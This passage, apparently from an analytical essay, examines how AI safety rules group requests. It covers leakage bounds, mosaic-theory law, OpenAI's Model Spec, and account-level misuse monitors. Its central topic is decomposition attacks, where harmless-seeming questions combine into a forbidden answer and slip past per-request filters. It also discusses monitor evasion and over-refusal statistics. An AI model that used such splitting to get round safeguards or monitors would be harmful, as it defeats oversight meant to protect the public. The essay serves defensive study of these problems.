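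Dwork's own response was to replace the absolute guarantee with a relative one, differential privacy. It limits how much difference one person's record can make to what the database releases. Let K be a procedure that turns a database into a partly random output. K gives ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

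Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about a tenth. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, her presence in it hardly affects the decision. Someone may still learn her height, and Dwork writes that "a bad disclosure can still occur", but the guarantee is that her own record will not cause it.

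One way to achieve this is to add random noise in proportion to the most that a single record can change the answer. One visitor changes an attendance figure by at most 1, so for ε = 0.1, Dwork's method adds noise with an average size of 10, and the museum might publish 405 instead of 412. It could also publish a figure for each hour of arrival, with the same amount of noise in each, because each visitor is counted in only one of them. Groups get weaker protection, since the limit on the change in probability for ten visitors together is a factor of e¹, or about 2.7.

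If ε were 0, changing one record would leave the probabilities of all outputs the same. Changing records one at a time can turn any database into any other, so the output would not depend on the data at all. This condition is noninterference for random outputs. A small positive ε relaxes it slightly for each person and much more for large groups, which is why the output can include accurate statistics about groups.

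Differential privacy helps the clerk little, because the painting's location is a single fact rather than one contribution among thousands. If the museum treated the location as a record and set ε to 0.1, the desk's reply could raise a visitor's chance of guessing the room from 12.5% to at most 13.8%. That protects the painting well but makes the reply useless as directions. The clerk should refuse to give the room number, though differential privacy suits the attendance figures.

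### Where a language model differs from the desk

The security methods carry over well when the secret is in the instructions or documents given to a language model. Suppose a payment assistant has a customer's 16-digit card number and may reveal only the last four digits. A tester can change the first twelve digits, repeat the same requests and compare the replies. Because a chatbot's replies vary even when the card number stays the same, the tester has to repeat each conversation many times and compare how often each kind of reply occurs. The policy is the same relation as the ticket machine's, and the tester knows every possible value of the secret.

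Many safety rules instead concern general knowledge, such as how a type of weapon works. A tester can't change these facts and ask again, as they could by moving the painting to room 6, because there is no ordinary situation in which the chemistry is different and everything else is the same. A developer could train a second model on texts that leave the subject out and compare the two models' answers. But the answers would also differ on many permitted subjects, because the forbidden knowledge overlaps with ordinary science, so strict noninterference would forbid large parts of a school textbook.

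General knowledge also has no fixed list of possible states. An equivalence relation needs a set to divide, such as the eight rooms or all the 16-digit numbers. The question "How can someone open this lock without its key?" has many correct answers, including some that nobody has discovered, so a rule-maker cannot list all the possibilities and sort them into groups.

Much of this knowledge is also public. The museum's desk can keep the location secret because visitors have no other easy way to learn it, but a library book may already contain the explanation that a model refuses to give. The model's answer would reveal nothing to somebody who has read the book, though it might save another person weeks of searching. Noninterference does not distinguish between these two people or measure the time saved.

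The auditing work's results on refusals do apply to general knowledge. When someone offers a model a guess about a forbidden subject, the model should decide whether to comment based on the subject of the guess and the conversation so far, not on whether the guess is right.

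## Several harmless requests that add up to a forbidden one

Query auditors take earlier answers into account, but most chatbot services use safeguards that judge only the current request, according to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A clerk who judges each question separately can correctly allow the ones about floor, wing and side, and the answers together will still tell the visitor where the painting is.

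### What makes a set of requests a decomposition

Let F be the forbidden question and Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ a person's requests. The requests are a decomposition of F if their combined question entails F and no single request does. In the notation for partitions, the combined question entails F when, for every pair of situations w and v,

if Qᵢ(w) = Qᵢ(v) for every i, then F(w) = F(v)

If the person has background knowledge, the test applies only to the situations consistent with it. For a visitor who already knows that the painting is upstairs, the questions about wing and side are a complete decomposition.

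Sameness here applies to sets of requests, and two sets can ask for the same information without having a request in common. Asking for the floor, wing and side identifies which of eight rooms it is. Asking "Is it in room 1?", "Is it in room 2?" and so on up to room 7 does too, because seven "no" answers leave only room 8.

There are too many forbidden sets for the director to list. Among sets of exactly three yes-or-no questions alone, 840 identify the room, and 72 of those include "Is it upstairs?" It is much easier to state the test and apply it to whatever the visitor has asked so far. The test should ignore requests that don't help answer the forbidden question, such as one about closing time. A request matters to a set if removing it would leave the forbidden question unanswered.

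The requests in a decomposition don't have to partly answer the forbidden question. Suppose the harpsichord also moves every night and is equally likely to be in any room, wherever the painting is. The answer to "Which room holds the harpsichord?" gives 0 bits about the painting's location. So does the answer to "How many rooms on from the harpsichord is the painting?" (counting on from room 1 after room 8), because each possible answer is equally likely for all eight locations of the painting. Together, the two answers give the exact room. A rule against partial answers would block the questions about floor, wing and side, but allow both of these.

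For several harmless requests to add up to a forbidden one, the same party must also receive all the answers. If three strangers each ask one of the museum questions and never speak to one another, none of them learns which room it is. Sun and colleagues include this condition in their definition, which covers tasks as well as questions. Under that definition, a harmful task needs several components, no single request supplies them all, and the task is complete only when one party holds all the answers. They prove that a service's ability to block such sets of requests without refusing ordinary users depends on how it can group the requests it receives.

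### The American rule on compilations

The United States government has long had a rule about sets of harmless items. President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out what officials may classify. Section 1.7(e) lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. An earlier order contained the same clause. The 2009 order still defined the rules in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that US Navy classifiers were told to consider compilations when updating their guides, because the Navy stores and transmits so much data.

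These conditions are close to the definition of a decomposition. Under a similar rule at the museum, a card listing the painting's floor, wing and side would be secret, even though no single entry on it would be. Unlike that definition, the order also covers compilations that reveal a sensitive relationship without fully answering any particular question, but it applies only if the official can identify or describe the damage disclosure would cause.

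The rule is weak because it protects the card but not the entries. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published in 1992 as an article in a periodical for classification specialists, argues that an adversary can simply collect the entries and make the card. It relies on a US Department of Energy principle that forbids dividing classified information so finely that every part is unclassified. Under this principle, a classified compilation must contain at least one classified part. When a compilation seems to reveal something new, officials have probably misjudged one of its parts. To avoid such mistakes, they should assume that the reader is an expert who knows everything already released.

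The chapter also contains a mistaken arithmetical argument, that because an unclassified item does no damage by definition, any number of them should do no damage in total. The two harpsichord questions are a counterexample, since each gives 0 bits about the painting alone and together they give all 3. The practical conclusion still holds, because withholding either answer protects the room. At the museum, the director would choose one of floor, wing and side and withhold it from everybody. That would probably be the side, since visitors need to know about the lift, and people with an innocent reason to ask about the side would not get an answer.

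When a secret can be revealed gradually, it is harder to say which piece matters. The chapter repeats a puzzle about 500 missile silos. If the location of one silo is unclassified and the list of all 500 is classified, should a list of 23 be classified, or a list of 499? Entailment doesn't help much here, because a list of 499 is nearly as damaging as the full list even though it doesn't entail the last silo's location. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar problem in 1959 with production records, each of which covered only a small amount of material. It classified enough of the records that nobody could work out a revealing total from the rest.

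### The mosaic theory in court

American lawyers call this kind of reasoning the mosaic theory. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), an appeals court compared modern intelligence gathering to "the construction of a mosaic". The theory matters most when someone requests records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government documents. According to the legal website Just Security, the government has used it more often against such requests since the 11 September 2001 attacks.

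The chapter on compilations describes a court case that depended on whether a set differs from its members. A reporter asked the US Army for the resource ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation said that the rating for a single unit was unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release them all, reasoning that different people could otherwise request the ratings one unit at a time. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), the appeals court reversed. It accepted statements from generals that the Army had always treated the ratings as classified, and that the full list was more sensitive than the single ratings. By then the Army had also changed its regulation to classify the ratings of single units, which is the remedy the chapter recommends.

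In another case, the National Security Council refused to release a list of the titles of its policy memoranda, although some of the titles were unclassified. The order of the titles showed how the government had reacted to events, which the titles alone did not. In 1978 a court allowed the Council to withhold the whole list, but did not rule out a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. So a compilation can reveal more than its individual items do if their arrangement is informative.

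Critics accept the basic idea but object to how agencies use it. David Pozen (2005), in the *Yale Law Journal*, called the mosaic theory essentially valid but found that agencies had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable and open to abuse. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly accepts as a truism that insignificant facts can become significant in combination, but writes that the government usually presents this as an argument for secrecy.

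The same objection applies to safety rules for AI. Nearly every question is equivalent to the forbidden one for some possible visitor, so a clerk who is allowed to refuse because "someone could combine this with something else" can refuse anything. A supervisor can check the clerk's claim if the clerk names the other pieces, as in "You already know the floor and the wing, so the side would identify the room." An agency may be unable to give such a reason in public without disclosing the secret, but it could give it to a judge.

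Language models make the factual part of the theory more pressing. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) warns that adversaries could use them to exploit the US government's openness. As pieces of information become easier to collect, it is less safe to rely on them staying scattered, but an agency should still have to say which pieces are dangerous.

### Measuring what the asker has learned

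*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how close an incomplete set of answers comes to the forbidden answer. It distinguishes two kinds of adversary. One wants a model to produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. The other wants the answer to a forbidden question, doesn't care which outputs supply it, and can partly succeed. Most jailbreak evaluations check each response separately for the forbidden output.

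Let p₀ be the asker's belief in the forbidden answer before the conversation, expressed as a probability, and p₁ the belief afterwards. The leakage is

leakage = p₁ × log (p₁ / p₀)

The museum visitor starts with a belief of 1/8 in the correct room. After the visitor hears the floor, the belief is 1/4 and the leakage is 1/4 × log₂ 2 = 0.25. After the wing, the belief is 1/2 and the leakage is 1/2 × log₂ 4 = 1. After the side, the belief is 1 and the leakage is 1 × log₂ 8 = 3. Each answer carries one bit, but the leakage rises by 0.25, then 0.75, then 2.

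The rises are unequal because of the factor p₁, the final belief. Without it, the measure would depend only on the ratio of the two beliefs. Glukhov and colleagues compare an adversary whose belief in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 with one whose belief rises from 0.001 to 0.009. Both beliefs grow ninefold, but the first adversary is now nearly sure of the answer, while the second still has almost no idea. Multiplying by p₁ gives 2.85 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. Checking only whether the adversary's best guess is correct would be even cruder, because it would miss any change in confidence that left the guess the same.

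The comparison has to be between the visitor's belief at the start of the conversation and their belief at the end. Suppose a supervisor instead scores each answer against the visitor's belief just before it and adds the scores. The floor scores 0.25, the wing 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, and the side 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. The total is 1.75, but the visitor now knows the room, and comparing the start with the end gives 3.

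The measure also counts only forbidden answers. If a question has several, the measure adds up the same expression for each. The usual alternative, mutual information, is the average reduction in someone's uncertainty about the answer, whether the answer is forbidden or permitted. By that standard, a clerk who responds to "How can I see the painting?" by persuading the visitor to join tomorrow's tour has disclosed a lot. Glukhov and colleagues consider such an outcome acceptable because the visitor has become confident of a permitted answer.

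In experiments, answers that had passed a model's safety filters still gave another model measurable information about questions the filters would have blocked.

### A limit for several answers

A company that wants to limit leakage must do so before it knows what people will ask or believe. Glukhov and colleagues therefore define a condition with two numbers, k and ε. A policy for replying meets the (k, ε) condition if, for every starting belief on an agreed list and every choice of k requests,

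average leakage from the k replies ≤ ε

Checking every combination of k requests is impractical, so they look for a guarantee that builds on single replies. Suppose a policy keeps the average leakage of each single reply to ε or less. They prove that

leakage from k replies ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + D_k

Here D₂ measures how much the second reply reveals about the first to somebody who already knows the forbidden answer, D₃ measures how much the third reveals about the first two, and so on. For floor, wing and side, these terms are all zero because anyone who knows the room can predict every reply. In the peer-reviewed version, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025), Glukhov and colleagues describe leakage in such cases as "additive over interactions".

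The harpsichord questions show why the formula needs the extra terms. Each reply leaks nothing by itself, so ε and kε are both 0. But somebody who knows where the painting is can calculate the second reply from the first, so D₂ is 3 bits if the museum treats all eight room numbers as forbidden answers. The limit is therefore 3 bits, which is what the two replies disclose together. A company that only adds up the leakage of single replies would certify the pair as harmless.

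In the proofs, "average" includes an average over the asker's own beliefs. Before hearing the reply, a visitor expects "upstairs" or "downstairs", each with probability one half. If the museum lists only room 5 as forbidden, "upstairs" leaks 0.25 and "downstairs" leaks 0, for an average of 0.125. If it lists all eight rooms, the measure is the same as mutual information, and the reply leaks 1 bit on average. The table compares these averages with the leakage on a night when the painting is in room 5.

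| Replies so far | Leakage on that night | Average, only room 5 listed | Average, all eight rooms listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Floor and wing | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Floor, wing and side | 3 | 0.375 | 3 |

Both averages grow in equal steps, as the theorem requires, but the figures for a single night do not. A museum that measured a leakage of 0.25 for each of the three questions separately, and multiplied by three, would calculate a maximum total leakage of 0.75, although the visitor ends up with 3. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about the scores an evaluator measures in individual conversations. It also assumes that the k requests are fixed in advance, while a real visitor can choose each question after hearing the last answer.

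*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) derives the minimum number of queries an adversary needs. If each reply gives I bits about some unknown property, reaching an error rate e takes at least log(1/e) / I queries. At 0.1 bits per reply, an error rate of 1% takes at least 67 queries, and 0.1% takes at least 100. Halving the leak per reply doubles the minimum. The formula suits replies that give only unreliable clues. It cannot hold for the clerk's exact answers, because three of them reduce the error to zero, whereas the formula would require infinitely many.

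### Replying one time in ten

Glukhov and colleagues construct a simple policy that meets the condition for single replies. They adapt it from a 1994 method for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. For each request, the system gives the model's real answer with probability t, and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. The probability is

t = ε / (leakage of the worst single answer)

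or 1 if that fraction is greater than 1. Since the empty reply leaks nothing, the average leakage is t times what it would have been, which is at most ε.

At the museum, with all eight rooms listed, the answer to the direct question leaks the most, at 3 bits. If ε is 0.3, then t is 0.3 / 3 = 0.1, so the clerk replies one time in ten. Whether the clerk replies is random and doesn't depend on the painting's location, so silence reveals nothing about where the painting is.

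But this limits only the average. One in ten visitors who ask for the room still learns it, which may be no better than having no rule if the museum wants to prevent a theft. If a visitor asks ten times and the clerk tosses a new coin each time, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To keep the total for ten requests within 0.3, the clerk would need a limit of 0.03 per request and would answer one time in a hundred.

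The clerk could instead toss once for each question and remember the result, so that asking again would not help. The clerk would then have to recognise the same question when it is reworded or asked in another language. Judging requests by leakage instead of wording was supposed to avoid that problem.

### What ordinary users lose

The cost of the policy follows in one line. Let u be the average value of the clerk's normal replies to a visitor, and suppose an empty reply is worth nothing. The new average is

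t × u + (1 − t) × 0 = t × u

In the policy Glukhov and colleagues define, t depends on the worst request anyone could make and is the same for every request. With t at 0.1, visitors get a tenth of the help they had before, and even someone looking for the toilets gets an answer only one time in ten.

A less wasteful version would set t separately for each question. The clerk would answer the direct question 10% of the time and the floor question, which leaks 1 bit, 30% of the time, and would always give the closing time. Each reply would still leak at most 0.3 bits on average. However, the clerk would also always answer both harpsichord questions, since neither answer leaks anything alone. Under the uniform policy, the clerk answers both only 1% of the time.

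Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on usefulness that applies to every policy meeting the single-reply condition. Suppose an ordinary user wants to know the answer to a question X, and F is a forbidden question. Then

what the user learns about X ≤ ε + H(X | F) + P

H(X | F) is the uncertainty about X that would remain for someone who knew the answer to F. The proof splits the information in a reply into what it reveals about F and what it adds about X once F is known. The policy limits the forbidden part of the information about F to ε, and the rest, P, is what the reply reveals about permitted answers to F. The information added about X is at most H(X | F), because that is all the uncertainty left. If there are several forbidden questions or possible starting beliefs, the smallest resulting limit applies.

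A visitor deciding whether to take the lift needs one bit, the floor. The room determines the floor, so H(X | F) is 0. With all eight rooms listed, there are no permitted answers, so P is also 0. The visitor can therefore learn at most 0.3 bits on average, however the museum designs its policy. The limit doesn't restrict a visitor who wants the closing time, because the painting's room gives no information about it.

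Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably make a model less useful to ordinary users. Their theorem supports this for people whose questions overlap with a forbidden one, but the loss can be zero for everybody else. How much usefulness a company sacrifices depends on how many of its users ask about neighbouring subjects, which the theorem does not determine. A rule about tonight's location of one painting would affect a few people who want the lift, while a rule about a branch of chemistry could affect most students of the subject.

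*SNEAK* (2026) tests whether a model can write messages that let an ally identify a secret without letting an outsider infer it. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the outsider more, and no model consistently helped the ally a lot while revealing little to the outsider. The trade-off is severe partly because the ally and the outsider want the same fact, as a heating engineer and a thief would at the museum desk.

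### What the guarantee takes for granted

To compute any of these limits, a company needs a list of the beliefs people might start with. If the list omits the beliefs of someone who knows what the humidity reading means, the guarantee doesn't cover that person. If it includes every belief anyone might hold, almost any reply could leak 3 bits to somebody, and even the version with separate probabilities would give nearly every visitor no answer nine times in ten. Differential privacy doesn't require such a list, but it isn't suited to protecting a single fact, such as which room the painting is in.

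The company also needs a list of forbidden questions and their forbidden answers. Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so they could read off the probability that a model assigned to each option. A request for instructions has no short list of possible answers, and there is no agreed way to assign a probability to every text that contains a working method.

To apply the policy, a company also needs to know the largest leakage that any request could cause, but it can't try every possible request. It can search for bad ones, but the search may miss the worst. If the true maximum is 3 bits and the company finds only 1.5, it will set t at 0.2 and leak up to 0.6 bits on average, twice what it promised. If, to be safe, it guesses too high, ordinary users get fewer answers than the limit would allow.

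Finally, the policy assumes that a safe reply leaks nothing. That is reasonable for an empty reply, but two studies found that it is not generally true of text a model writes after being given a secret. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) had models write about unrelated subjects and tested whether a guesser could pick the secret from two candidates. The guesser was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance, which corresponds to at least 0.26 bits of information. Telling the models to avoid the subject did not remove the leak, because conspicuous avoidance is also a clue. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless outputs carry some information about it. The study suggests that training and output filters may not be enough without a mathematical guarantee on how the model generates text. A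 company that relied on the coin-toss policy would have to include leaks from harmless replies in its worst-case calculation.

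## What a rule should hold fixed: information, intent or capability

Leakage, like question entailment, groups requests by the information in their answers. A rule can also group them by topic, by intent (why a person asks) or by capability (what the person can do with the answers). The museum's rule would cover different requests in each case.

### Four ways to group requests

A topic rule covers every request about a subject, such as the painting. It is the easiest kind to apply, because a clerk can usually recognise a subject without working out what an answer would reveal. Rewording a question, translating it, or splitting it into questions about the painting's floor, wing and side doesn't change the topic. A ban on the whole topic may be justified when a single disclosure would be catastrophic and few people have an ordinary reason to ask. But at the museum, it would block harmless questions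 about the artist and still allow the one about humidity.

A rule about information covers any request whose answer would settle the forbidden question, whatever the request's subject. The clerk can apply it without judging anyone's motives, so nobody gains by lying about them. Two people who ask the same question get the same reply, though sometimes they should get different ones. Suppose a nurse and a poisoner both ask how much of a common medicine is dangerous. The nurse wants to keep a patient below that dose and the poisoner wants to exceed it, but they need the same number, so the rule has to allow both requests or forbid both.

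A rule based on intent can treat a nurse and a poisoner differently even when they ask the same question. It can also group requests that have no information in common. A thief might ask where a painting hangs, when the guards change shifts and whether a van can park outside. None of these answers reveals another, but all of them serve the same plan. Almost any fact could serve a plan, though, so a clerk who knows that a visitor is a thief still doesn't know which answers to withhold. The clerk also has to discover the visitor's intent, usually from whatever the visitor chooses to say.

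Capability is closest to the harm that most rule-makers want to prevent. On this view, an answer matters if it lets someone do something they couldn't have done before, or could have done only with much more effort. The nurse can have the dose because the leaflet in the box probably gives it, so the poisoner gains little from the answer. But "they could find it anyway" is a poor excuse when several sources can each use it. Suppose the museum has two information desks, and each clerk gives out the painting's room because the other desk would do so anyway. Each clerk is right that refusing alone would change little, but because both answer, everyone who asks learns the room.

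Capability also varies from person to person, since some people already know what an answer would tell them, and the clerk usually can't tell who they are. So it makes sense to use capability to choose the forbidden questions and information to apply the rule. The director can estimate once what a typical visitor could do with the room number, and the clerk then only has to decide whether answering a request would reveal it. A drawback is that the clerk will sometimes refuse people who already know the answer.

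### What OpenAI's rules hold fixed

Outsiders can check few developers' rules against these distinctions. *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, lists no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI publishes its *Model Spec*, although the institute notes that the company's usage policies take precedence where the two conflict. The *Model Spec* also states aims, so a model may behave differently. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it a "north star" and describe continuing work to bring the company's systems closer to it.

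The table sets out the relevant rules in the version of October 2025. None of the later changes that OpenAI has listed concerns them.

| Matter | OpenAI's rule | What the rule holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording or translation by the model | Disallowed content in another form counts as the content itself | Information |
| Text that the user supplies | The model may translate or summarise it, but not add to it | Capability |
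| Level of detail | General facts are acceptable, detailed steps are not | Information, as a sign of capability |
| Stated purpose | A declared plan to break the law leads to a refusal | Intent |
| Public availability | Private facts about people stay private even if they are online | Information |
| Confidential instructions | The model may not give a version from which someone could reconstruct them | Information, including what follows from it |
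| Requests split over several turns | The rules on hazardous information and illicit behaviour do not mention them | Nothing stated |

Topic is deliberately left out of the last column. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says that people should be able to explore ideas "no matter how challenging or controversial a topic may be". In one of its sample conversations, the user writes only "legal insider trading". The model should explain how company insiders can lawfully trade their own firm's shares, and a refusal counts as a violation.

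Translation appears twice in the table, with opposite results. When a model produces forbidden content in another language, OpenAI treats the translation as the content itself, so it is forbidden too. When the user supplies a restricted text, the model may translate, paraphrase, summarise or reformat it, because someone who already has a text gains little from another version. OpenAI assumes in both cases that a translation is the same content as the original, and the results differ because of who supplies that content.

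This exception assumes that anyone who has a text also knows what it says. Suppose a visitor who can't read Portuguese finds a note in Portuguese that names the painting's room. The visitor learns the location only when the clerk translates the note. OpenAI replies that many simpler tools can translate, which is a fair answer if the visitor has a phone. The company also keeps the exception narrow. A model may not fill in missing parts of a restricted text, correct instructions meant for harmful activities, or use a title or web address to fetch the text. Each of these would give users something they did not supply. The exception never applies to sexual content involving minors, even if the user already has the text.

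OpenAI distinguishes between what a user has and what a user could find. If someone uploads a directory of former students and asks for a table of names and phone numbers, the model should make the table. If someone asks for the social security numbers of a company's employees, the model should refuse even if the numbers have leaked online. Capability explains only part of this difference. Finding the numbers takes some effort, so the model's help would add a little capability, but the employees also have an interest in people not sharing their details, even if others already have. The rule against reproducing the full lyrics of a copyrighted song has even less to do with capability. It applies even though many websites print the lyrics, because the concern is the copying rather than what a reader could do with the words.

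For information with both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI limits the level of detail. A model may describe an illegal drug in general terms and name its components, but may not give the quantities, temperatures or durations that would make the description a recipe. In terms of partitions, the company allows a coarse question and forbids a finer one, as the museum does when it tells visitors the floor but not the room. This works well when people with harmless reasons need less detail than people with harmful ones, but it doesn't help with the nurse, who needs the exact dose.

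One limit may not suit every kind of harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of the document, would split the rule on hazardous information into one rule for catastrophic risks and another for self-harm, because one of them has to be "far more robust to workarounds". A company could then use a wider definition of sameness for one rule than for the other.

### When the purpose decides

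OpenAI illustrates its rule on stated purpose with two requests about the volume of a sphere. In the first, a user wants help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for the volume to buy enough explosives, and the model should refuse. In the second, a user only asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of that size. The model should answer that it is 4π/3, or about 4.19 cubic metres, and a refusal counts as a violation.

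The two users want the same number, which anyone can work out from a school textbook, so neither information nor capability can justify treating them differently. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has declared an illicit purpose would be an "implicit endorsement" of it. OpenAI also marks as a violation a reply that declines to help with the bomb and then gives the volume of an ordinary sphere. This is a coherent rule about what a model should take part in, but it does very little to keep information from people because it affects only those who announce their plans. The company also forbids its models to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

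A harmless stated purpose counts for less. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is leaning towards a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model may offer general arguments on subjects that interest him, but may not tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that users could otherwise pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The two examples are consistent, because a stated bad purpose is better evidence than a stated good one when people have an obvious motive to invent good purposes and hardly any motive to invent bad ones.

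Sometimes a request's wording matters because of what it suggests about the user. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. It is common knowledge that hardware shops sell rope, so the answer adds almost no information or capability. The model should still respond with concern and point to sources of help, because the user may be in danger. This rule wouldn't work if it grouped requests by their answers, because it would then treat this user the same as a climber who asks where to buy a rope.

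### The strictest definition protects the company's own instructions

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can give them confidential instructions. A model may not disclose these word for word, in paraphrase, or in any other form that "could enable reconstruction". OpenAI adds that a refusal should not reveal anything about the contents. Query auditors face the same problem when a refusal reveals the answer. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who uses a training manual to help customers but keeps the manual private.

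As written, the company's rules define sameness more broadly when protecting a developer's instructions than when restricting instructions for weapons. The rule against hazardous information covers disguised forms of the content but does not mention pieces from which someone could rebuild it. The difference is reasonable because a developer's instructions are one fixed text that few people need to see, while the pieces of hazardous knowledge are often ordinary science.

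OpenAI points out that a detailed policy against revealing hazardous information may itself contain that information. The museum's rule avoids this problem because the director can tell everybody that the painting's room is secret without saying which room it is. But a company that listed exactly which facts make up a forbidden procedure would have published the procedure. Users may therefore have to accept a vaguer definition than the one the company's own systems apply.

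### Message, conversation, account or group

OpenAI leaves some misuse to systems outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity, because the model often has too little context to identify it. Whoever builds such a system has to choose whether to assess a single conversation, one person's requests over time, or the requests of a group. A clerk who remembers the conversation can refuse the third of the questions about floor, wing and side. If the visitor leaves after two questions and returns an hour later, the museum needs a record of what that visitor asked. If three friends ask one question each, it needs a record linking them.

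A rule about information should group requests by whoever ends up with all the answers. No company can observe this directly, and an account is only an approximation, because a family may share one and one person may have several. The museum might combine a mother's question about the floor with her son's question about the wing because they share an account, or fail to connect two questions that one person asked from different accounts.

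Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, chose the account as their unit and tracked capability separately from intent. They argue that a stated purpose is easy to change, whereas the model's outputs are a record of what a person has actually received. By a capability they mean something that a conversation has produced and that a person could combine with other pieces into a harmful whole. Experts first list the components of each harmful project. The detector then marks which components each conversation supplied. If vⱼ is the set of marks from conversation j, the account's record is

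V = v₁ ∪ v₂ ∪ v₃ ∪ …

so a component counts once, however often the person receives it. The detector flags the account when V contains a chosen share of the components of any listed project. At the museum, this would be a card for each visitor with boxes for floor, wing and side. Ten questions about the floor would fill one box.

In the test, published in August 2026, this detector had an F1 score of 84.0%, compared with 61.0% for one that judged each conversation alone. A third detector, which made a single judgement from a selection of suspicious messages across the account, scored 81.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across the account instead of at single conversations, and the evidence for tracking capability in particular is much weaker. Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, and their method can find only projects that experts have already broken into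 components. The museum's card would miss the pair of questions about the harpsichord unless the director had thought of them beforehand.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) describes a monitor that compares each new request with related ones from other accounts and occasionally uses a language model to judge them together. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 85.0% of attack campaigns, compared with 68.3% for a monitor that judged each transcript alone. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, so these figures do not measure the share of harmful requests stopped. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

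Applying a rule to a series of requests raises the question of when the series becomes harmful. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, published in October, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested the timing of monitors' alarms on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In each harmful transcript, they marked a window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carried out the harmful goal. A monitor got credit only if its first alarm fell inside the window.

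On requests split into parts, monitors that rated the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Yet their first alarm fell inside the window in only 33% to 50% of harmful transcripts, usually because it came too early. The labels may explain some of these mistimed alarms. When Pramod and colleagues had a second model label 40 transcripts, it chose exactly the same starting message as the first in only 67.5% of them. Accepting alarms up to four messages early raised the share of well-timed alarms by 14 to 27 percentage points for five monitors, but many alarms still fell outside the window.

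An alarm raised before the window opens can stop innocent users as well as harmful ones, because the agent has done nothing harmful yet and an innocent user could have had the same conversation up to that point. For example, a clerk who raises the alarm when someone asks for the floor will stop some thieves early, but will also stop everyone who wants to take the lift.

### What wider units cost

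Brown and colleagues measured both the attacks their monitors caught and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The monitor that judged a wider unit than a single transcript did better on both. When set to catch 85% of campaigns, it refused something in 4.30% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.01% for the monitor that judged single transcripts.

Even so, 4.30% is a lot. If there are 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor wrongly interrupts 4.3 conversations for each harmful one in the traffic. Even if it stopped every harmful conversation, about four in five of the conversations it interrupted would be harmless, and the proportion would be higher on a service where misuse is rarer. At a stricter setting, the monitor interrupted only 1.47% of harmless conversations, about a third as many, but it caught 65.8% of campaigns, 19 percentage points fewer.

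Averages like these can't be used to identify those people. The experiment took its harmless traffic from coding sessions and web chats, and its "harmful" tasks from security exercises, including competitions in which participants practise by breaking into deliberately flawed systems. Brown and colleagues used the exercises as a stand-in for misuse, and say they are not claiming models should refuse them. But many people who attempt such exercises are students learning to defend systems. The 4.30% doesn't include them, because the experiment counted their kind of work as an attack.

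Students are at particular risk from a record that never expires, because a good course covers a subject piece by piece, as a decomposition does. Suppose a forbidden project has five components, and each harmless conversation has a 1% chance of supplying each one, independently of the others. If the detector flags an account that has three, the chance of a false alarm is under 1% after ten conversations and about 74% after a hundred. These numbers are invented, and real conversations are not independent, but in general, the longer honest people use a service, the more they resemble someone collecting the pieces.

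The museum can easily solve this by throwing its cards away every morning, when last night's location no longer matters. But knowledge of how a weapon works stays dangerous for decades, so a company has no natural date to delete its records. If it deletes them after a month, it will miss slower projects, but keeping them means holding years of people's questions about their health, work and families in order to find a few dangerous combinations.

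Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Comparing accounts extends the surveillance, because a company has to search the conversations of people it has no reason to suspect. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or network addresses. They also suggest using records across conversations to notice when a user's delusions or personal crisis are getting worse. That could help people in serious trouble, but a system introduced to look for weapon components would then also track users' mental health.

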